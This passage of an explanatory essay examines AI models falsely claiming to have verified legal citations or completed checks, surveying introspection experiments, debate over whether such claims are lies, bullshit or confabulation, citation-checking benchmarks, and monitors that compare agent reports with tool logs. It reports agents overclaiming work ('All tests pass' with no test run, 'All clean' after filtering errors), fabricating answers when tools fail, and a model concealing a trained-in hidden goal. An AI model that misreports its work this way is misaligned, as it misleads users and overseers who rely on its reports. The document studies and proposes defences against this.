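Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might take a professor's suggestion as a reason to reconsider, find a sound argument for the suggested answer, and write down only the argument. The written steps would be part of its actual reasoning but would omit the hint's role. A model may also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning, so a mention alone doesn't show that the hint mattered.

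This objection is fair, so a low rate doesn't prove the written steps are fake. But it matters less to someone who wants to know why a model called a case real. An account that leaves out the decisive influence doesn't explain this, even if the model performed every step in it.

### Evidence for limited introspection

None of this rules out introspection, meaning a self-report that is caused by, and accurate about, the internal state it describes. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) tested for it by training one model to predict its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a certain prompt would be an odd or even number. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it presumably has information that was not in the shared training examples.

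A Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. When the researchers used further training to change a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed to match, although they had not trained it on facts about the new behaviour.

But the ability was modest. Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. It did not help with longer tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write, and writing a legal brief is surely more like writing a story than producing a single number.

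The interpretation is also disputed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) summarises a criticism by Song and colleagues, who argue that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, and every model resembles itself most. Lindsey concludes that models have special access to what they have learned, but that these experiments don't show any awareness of their own processing.

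Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to test for such awareness directly. He recorded a model's activations when a prompt mentioned a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern that represents bread. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought".

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right word in about 20% of trials. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one.

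A positive report in this experiment is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model reports 20% of those, a trial without a report still has about a 44% chance of containing an injection (0.4 divided by 0.9). Lindsey also warns that much of the colourful detail in the successful reports, such as how the thought "feels", may be made up.

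### A planted word

Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles a user questioning a chatbot about its earlier answer. He gave Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to reply with a random, unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident.

But when Lindsey added the bread pattern to the activations before the forced reply, Claude more often claimed the word as its own choice and invented a reason for it. Adding a pattern for another word did not have this effect, nor did adding the bread pattern after the reply. The model must have drawn on its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say the word, which is a kind of introspection. But its answer was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

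### Replications in open models

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the injection experiment on open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. With the standard prompt, the model detected some injections and never reported one that wasn't there. When the researchers framed the task as a story, or as a conversation between characters called Alice and Bob, it reported injections that had not happened.

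The ability to detect injections comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo's developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training, and its false reports stopped after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Training on good answers alone did not have the same effect.

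Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability. The researchers suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, so they removed the pattern of activations linked to refusals. Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's reports about its internal state therefore depend partly on what it was trained to say, and a denial may reflect that training more than the state itself.

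All these experiments concern something in the model's activations. A lookup in a legal database takes place outside the model, so introspection cannot detect whether it happened.

### Whether the model ran a check

When a model's input includes the transcript, the model can find out what it did by reading its tool calls and their results. Lindsey's definition of introspection explicitly excludes anything a model could infer from its own earlier output. If an agent reports that it looked up eighteen of thirty citations, and the transcript shows eighteen lookups, the report is accurate without any introspection.

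A model's tool calls are recorded in its transcript, where it can read them, unlike the internal steps it uses to add numbers. False claims about tool use must therefore have a different cause from Claude's false account of how it adds. The agents in OverclaimBench, for example, claimed to have read files that their transcripts showed they had not opened.

Reading the record can still be difficult. An agent can confirm that it opened one file by finding a single entry, but to confirm that it checked every citation in a brief, it has to compare the list of citations with the list of lookups and notice what is missing. It may also skip this comparison and write the kind of closing report that usually follows such a task, and training may have rewarded it for doing so.

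Researchers could adapt the method used by Binder and colleagues to help separate these causes, by giving the finished transcript to a second model and asking it what the first model had checked. Both models would have the same text, so the first would have no private advantage. If both answered incorrectly, the record would probably be too long or confusing. If only the first did, the record was readable, and the cause would more likely be a habit from training or a tendency to stay consistent with earlier claims.

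This only works if the record is complete. Software sometimes shortens a long session to save space, and a main agent may receive only a summary of what its subagents did. A model asked about a missing step can't read the lost text or recover it by introspection, so it can accurately say only that it has no record of a check.

Schwartz's conversation with ChatGPT was short and contained no search. To answer his question accurately, the model would have needed to identify that no search had taken place, and perhaps also to have information about which tools the product had. DeVilling gives a similar example from 2024, in which a commercial model stated the exact time in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no access to live data, it agreed and apologised. The admission was correct, but because the user had just supplied the information, it is poor evidence that the model would have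 corrected itself without being told.

### Is a false verification claim a lie?

At the sanctions hearing in *Mata*, one of Schwartz's lawyers said that ChatGPT "kept lying to him". Lying usually means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive someone. OpenAI's Wi-Fi example is the best case for saying that a model lied. The model had generated the true answer but gave the user the opposite one, and its reasoning included what the user might realise.

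A model's statements can also differ from what researchers find inside it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the programs that score models' answers. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found signals in its activations that represented those biases. Because they had deliberately built in the secrecy, the experiment does not show that such gaps are common.

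The main objection to calling these claims lies is that lying requires a belief and an intention, and in most cases there is no evidence of either. Nothing in Schwartz's screenshots suggests that ChatGPT internally represented the fact that it had not checked, and it may just have been imitating human writing.

### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called "bullshit". A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit at least in a "soft" sense, which requires indifference to the truth but no intention to mislead anyone.

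Despite his title, DeVilling agrees that the model isn't lying. He argues that the indifference comes from training, because when people rate answers for being helpful and polished, a model is rewarded for seeming reliable whether or not it has evidence. He defines bullshit as an assertion whose forcefulness depends on its effect on the audience rather than on the evidence, so he doesn't have to decide whether a model has beliefs.

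The view fits *Mata* well. ChatGPT gave the kind of assurance a worried lawyer would want, and there is no sign that its answer depended on whether the case existed. Anthropic also uses Frankfurt's word, "bullshit", for the cosine example.

However, this description is too strong for models in general. The signals for familiar and unfamiliar names affect whether a model answers or declines, so what it asserts depends partly on what it has learned. Human raters also catch some errors, and developers train models to admit ignorance, so the reward depends partly on truth. DeVilling presents no new data on how strongly raters prefer confident falsehoods. A more defensible claim is that training may produce much more indifference to truth in claims about checking than in claims about facts, since raters can seldom catch a false "I double-checked".

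### Confabulation

In medicine, confabulation means that a patient with a damaged memory gives a false account of past events without intending to deceive, and typically believes it. Anthropic says a model "confabulates" when a name is familiar enough to switch off the model's default refusal and the model then gives a plausible but untrue answer.

The planted word is the strongest support for this view. Lindsey chose the word, but Claude claimed it as its own and gave a reason for choosing it, because its activations were those of a model about to say it. Claude filled a gap in its information with a plausible story, much as a patient might. Its account of carrying the 1 is similar, but nobody had to tamper with the model to get it.

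The comparison does not hold in other cases. A patient who confabulates has lost access to the real events, but an agent with a full transcript can read the record. "Confabulation" also implies that the model is trying to give a true account and failing. Hicks and his co-authors reject "hallucination" for much the same reason, since it suggests that the model misperceives something it is trying to report. Nothing shows that ChatGPT was trying to recall a check when it told Schwartz about one.

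### Evidence that could decide between them

The three descriptions make different predictions about a model's activations at the moment it falsely writes that it has checked a case.

| Description | What researchers would expect to find | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | A signal that no check took place, and one for what the user is likely to find out | The claim becomes rarer if the model represents the user as able to find out |
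| Indifference | No signal about whether a check took place, or one that plays no part in the claim | The claim stays the same |
| Confabulation | A false signal that a check did take place | The claim disappears when the signal does |

Researchers could start with existing methods by recording the activations that follow real searches, extracting a pattern for "a search took place", and looking for it when a model makes a false verification claim. They could then add or remove the pattern, as Lindsey did with words. Indifference would be the hardest of the three to confirm, because current tools capture only part of a model's computation and may miss a signal that is there.

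Until someone does this, the best description probably varies by case. Indifference best fits ChatGPT's answer to Schwartz, since it assumes neither a hidden belief nor a false memory. The Wi-Fi report is much closer to a lie. When agents overclaim, the transcripts show that their reports are false but not why the models wrote them, and the cause may differ between models. "False verification claim" is the safer term because a transcript is enough to establish it.

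Whether a model is lying, confabulating or indifferent to the truth would matter to anyone trying to catch false claims by monitoring its activations. If the model were lying, it would have an internal signal that contradicts its words, which a monitor could in principle detect. If it were confabulating, the signal would agree with the false claim, so the monitor would miss it. If it were indifferent, there might be no relevant signal at all.

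## Checks that do not depend on the model's word

Without relying on what a model writes, a lawyer can check a citation by looking up the decision in the law reports, and can often check the model's claim to have verified it by looking at the search records kept by the software around the model.

### One citation, step by step

The long passage from *Varghese* in the *Mata* filing cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008), which has the same name and volume number as a real Supreme Court decision.

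The checker starts by finding the citation in the brief and separating its parts. A program can do most of this, since a number followed by "F.3d" and another number is an easy pattern to find. Short forms are harder. Liu and colleagues give the example of "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09", where looking up page 608 returns nothing because the decision begins on page 599. The checker also has to match each citation with its quotation and legal point. Liu and colleagues used a language model for that, and kept its output only if the words appeared exactly in the brief.

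The next check is to look up the citation in a database. For example, no decision begins at 516 F.3d 1237, which is the third page of *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*. A program with a complete database can establish this almost instantly, but a failed lookup doesn't show that anyone invented the case, because people mistype citations. Liu and colleagues found more than ten human errors in briefs filed before 2022, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659".

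So the checker searches for the name and finds the real *Zicherman*, a 1996 decision at 516 U.S. 217. A program can compare names and allow for abbreviations and misspellings, but it can't tell whether "F.3d" was a slip for "U.S." Here the page, court and year are wrong too, which makes a slip unlikely. A person in a hurry might still assume it was one and correct the reference.

Anyone who opens the 1996 decision can then search it for the quoted passage, which is not there because ChatGPT made it up. An ordinary text search is better for this step than a language model because any changed word will prevent a match. Harmless differences, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking", will also prevent a match, so a reader has to decide which differences matter and whether the quotation leaves out something important.

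The last step is to judge whether the decision supports the point, which requires a reader who understands the argument. The real *Zicherman* does not deal with the time limit, so the citation fails even if it is corrected to refer to that case. The reader also has to check elsewhere whether a later court has overruled the decision, because CourtListener doesn't record this.

### How well AI agents find the errors

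Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short excerpts to find out how much of this work an AI agent can do. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs and planted errors of their five types in half of them. The other 300 are statements by older language models about what a case decided. The researchers checked these by hand against Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct.

The agent could look up citations on CourtListener, open and search opinions, and search the web, with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. The researchers scored it on 390 excerpts using three measures. Recall is the share of the errors that the agent flagged. Precision is the share of its flags that pointed to a real error. The F1 score combines the two:

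F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The score is closer to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a high F1 just by flagging everything.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) with search | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 with search took 15.3 steps per excerpt on average. It found most of the errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

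False alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in an ordinary brief than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contain an error. Suppose a brief has thirty citations, two of them wrong, and false alarms stay in proportion to the number of correct citations. On average, GPT-5 would find 1.7 of the two errors and raise about 11 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 1.3 and raise about two. This is a rough estimate, since an agent can flag several things in one citation, but it shows the choice a law firm would face. Someone who was going to look up all thirty citations anyway could tolerate 11 false alarms, but they would be a problem for a court clerk who wants to know which briefs to worry about.

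The table below shows the recall for each type of error.

| Error | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Citation to nothing | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Name belongs to another case | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page cited | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case does not support the point | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score on nonexistent citations slightly overstates performance, because the researchers created those errors with series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", while ChatGPT's inventions in *Mata* used real series and plausible volumes.

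The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each, but GPT-5 still used up all thirty steps on 29.5% of them. When it reached a dead end, it often ran the same search again. In some runs it stopped before checking every citation it had identified. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations.

### What a free database leaves out

Agents did worst on wrong page numbers partly because free sources often lack them. Commercial publishers add page numbers when they format an opinion, and 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

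Gaps in a case database cause false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. The weaker models seem to have treated absence from one database as proof that a case was invented, while the stronger ones looked elsewhere. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, which the brief cited by its Westlaw number, GPT-5 found a federal court document that cites the same case under the same number. That is decent evidence that the case exists, but it doesn't show what the case decided.

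Part of the problem is the price of looking up cases, which a better model can't fix. According to Liu and colleagues, commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 per query, and the federal courts' own system charges by the page. People without lawyers are the least likely to pay, and they account for most of the US entries in Charlotin's database. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so a Canadian tribunal could write that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". CourtListener, a free US database, isn't complete enough for an American judge to fairly say the same.

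### Whether the decision supports the point

A model can still misjudge a citation when it has the right text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) corrupted some of the citations in paragraphs from court opinions and briefs. He then gave 14 model configurations each paragraph with the text of the authority it cited, and asked whether the citation supported the claim. When he swapped in an unrelated case, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he kept the case and changed only the page, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

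The prompt contained the wrong page's text, so a lack of database access can't explain these misses. The models tended to accept a page on the same topic as the claim, even if it didn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Telling the models to check that the cited page supported the claim helped, but it also made them reject more good citations.

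Some models caught more errors but also rejected more valid citations. GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages in court opinions but rejected 34.9% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and rejected 4.1% of the valid citations. Some pages counted as wrong may have been acceptable, since a nearby page of the same opinion can also support the claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

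In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) report much higher scores on a related task. They gave models the full text of a New York appeal decision and a one-line description of it, and asked whether the decision supported the description, contradicted it or did neither. The best models answered correctly up to 97% of the time. A model can often catch a contradiction by finding one sentence, such as "affirmed" where the description has "reversed". Missing support was harder to detect, because the model has to read the whole opinion to conclude that the point isn't there. Accuracy fell most when the description mentioned a plausible precedent the court had never cited.

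In the best-known test of commercial legal research tools, Magesh and colleagues found that products which searched a legal database before answering still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, as Demir recounts. The products included Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and some were advertised as free of hallucinations. Both the models and the products have changed since, so these figures don't show how reliable a tool on sale in late 2026 is. The cause of the errors may well remain, since a model can retrieve a real decision and still describe it incorrectly.

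### When a second model adds evidence

Lawyers have asked one AI to check another's citations and still filed fake ones. A second model is useful to the extent that it rejects the first model's errors, and it will accept many of them if the two tend to be wrong about the same things.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Pairing the two best models therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will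 be independent.

The overlap in law may be greater. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions from memory, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

A second model can reduce errors even if it doesn't look anything up. Demir tested a cheap "decision model" from Perplexity, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, as a check on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither model consulted a source, and the right holding was sometimes missing from the list of options. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if the decision model agreed, that fell to 9.4%. But the share of items sent to a person even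 though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

In the same results, the decision model repeated about half of Gemini's wrong choices (9.4 out of 18.4). Working alone, it chose a wrong holding in about a quarter of all items. If those errors had been unrelated to Gemini's and spread evenly over the wrong options, it would have repeated only about 5% of Gemini's wrong choices.

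Disagreement between two models is therefore an easy way to decide what to look up first, but when they agree, there is still a considerable risk that both are wrong. Demir's test also used a fixed list of real holdings, so it is weak evidence of whether two models would both accept an invented case.

A second model that opens the court decision adds a different kind of evidence, because the text it reads did not come from either model's memory. But if both models rely on the same database, both may reject a real case that the database is missing.

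A model's explanation of its verdict is a poor substitute for a source. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. In larger tests with AI raters, adding outside information, such as the result of an external fact-check, helped the raters catch errors, but rewording the explanations didn't. The students judged mathematics rather than law, but a reader can at least check each step of a mathematical argument on the page, and usually can't do that with a legal explanation.

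### Comparing the report with the record

Comparing a model's report with its transcript can be simple. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported "All tests pass." Its log held twelve actions that read files or searched their text, and none that ran a test. A program that listed the commands could have caught this. For a legal brief, a program could list every citation the agent claims to have verified and search the recorded tool calls for each one.

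However, most false reports are subtler than that. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. It also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong. Only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In 69.3%, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, often after real edits and tests, and counting tool calls would miss nearly all of these claims.

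Some of the agents relied on a real check of the wrong thing. After submitting a fix, one reported that a website was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for an older version. The lawyer in *Brooks* had the same problem with a human check, because his clerk had checked a draft that was never filed.

Yang and colleagues then built a detector. They gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the record of the work that preceded it, and instructions based on the kinds of false claim they had found. It flagged 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its flags were right. When they only asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it flagged 59.7%, and 78.8% of its flags were right. This is a good result for a second model that reads the record, and the specific instructions clearly helped. But the researchers scored the detector against their own annotations, and all the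 reports were about software.

### Records that link each claim to its evidence

A transcript of a long session can be too long for anyone to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that lets a reviewer start from a claim and work backwards. The system copies the agent's transcript while the agent works and splits it into records, such as a command and its output. A language model then groups the records into stages of work and adds labelled links, such as a test that "checked" a file or a result that "supports" a conclusion.

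In one of the two examples, an agent added a function to a programming library, tested it, noticed a gap, patched it and tested again. Its final report mentioned one passing run. The linked record shows which test covered which behaviour, so a reviewer can tell how much evidence supports the claim of success.

The copied records are reliable because an ordinary program makes them, but the links are a model's interpretation and may be wrong, as Kim, Miao and Liu acknowledge. They did not measure how often the links are right. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) measures a similar step on 2,335 claims from existing fact-checking collections. The system's F1 score was 0.792 for evidence that contradicted the claim, 0.725 for evidence that supported it, and 0.599 for missing evidence. Missing support was also hardest for Demir and Canbaz's models.

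Legal citations may suit this kind of record better than most claims, because a reference such as 516 F.3d 1237 is a fixed string that a program can match to the lookup containing it without having to interpret it.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing is missing from it. A table of "verified citations" that the model fills in itself is still a self-report. The surrounding software has to write the log and store it where the model can't edit it. Even then, showing that nobody has altered the log doesn't prove that it is complete.

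### A monitor that checks answers against tool outputs

Software can also make the comparison before the user receives the answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested a monitor that does this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks that involved files, databases and web requests, and made one of the tools fail in each of 2,100 runs. Without the monitor, the agent fabricated an answer in 17.3% of the runs, stating a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

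Their first version of the monitor asked a language model whether the final answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The researchers replaced most of that judgement with code that extracts the main values from the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output. If the answer is a total or an average, the code recalculates it from the retrieved data. A language model then checks only whether the agent has answered the question. After a rejection, the agent gets one chance to revise.

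A stronger model also monitored each run and could send the agent corrections after an error appeared. With the whole system, fabrication fell to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the final language-model check, fabrication was 13.4%.

The monitor helped least when a tool returned incomplete data without an error message. Fabrication in those runs fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one of them, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The sum was correct for the rows it had, so comparing it with the tool's output would not reveal the mistake. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted because there was no error message to trigger it.

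A legal research agent could easily run into the same problem. If a database returns only the first half of an opinion, the agent may quote the court's description of an argument, matching the record word for word, and miss that the court went on to reject that argument.

### What a recorded search proves

A log entry proves that a search ran and what it returned, but not that the model read the result or that the result supports the claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a program to check its code but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". Only one line remained, a summary with 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean." A later run found an error and showed that the program prints the same line even when there are errors.

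The table applies this to the statements an agent might make about a citation.

| Agent's statement | Record that would support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "I looked the case up" | A lookup containing the reference | Whether it found anything |
| "The case exists" | A result with the same name, reference, court and year | Nothing, if the database is reliable |
| "I read the opinion" | A result containing the full text | Whether the text affected the answer |
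| "The quotation is accurate" | An exact match in that text | Whether the context changes its meaning |
| "The case supports the point" | The passage the agent relied on | Whether a lawyer would agree |

No log can settle the last row. But developers could require the agent to copy the passage it relied on for each citation, and have a program confirm that the passage appears in the retrieved opinion at the cited page. The lawyer would still have to read the case, but could start with the copied passage, which is most likely to show whether the case supports the point it is cited for.
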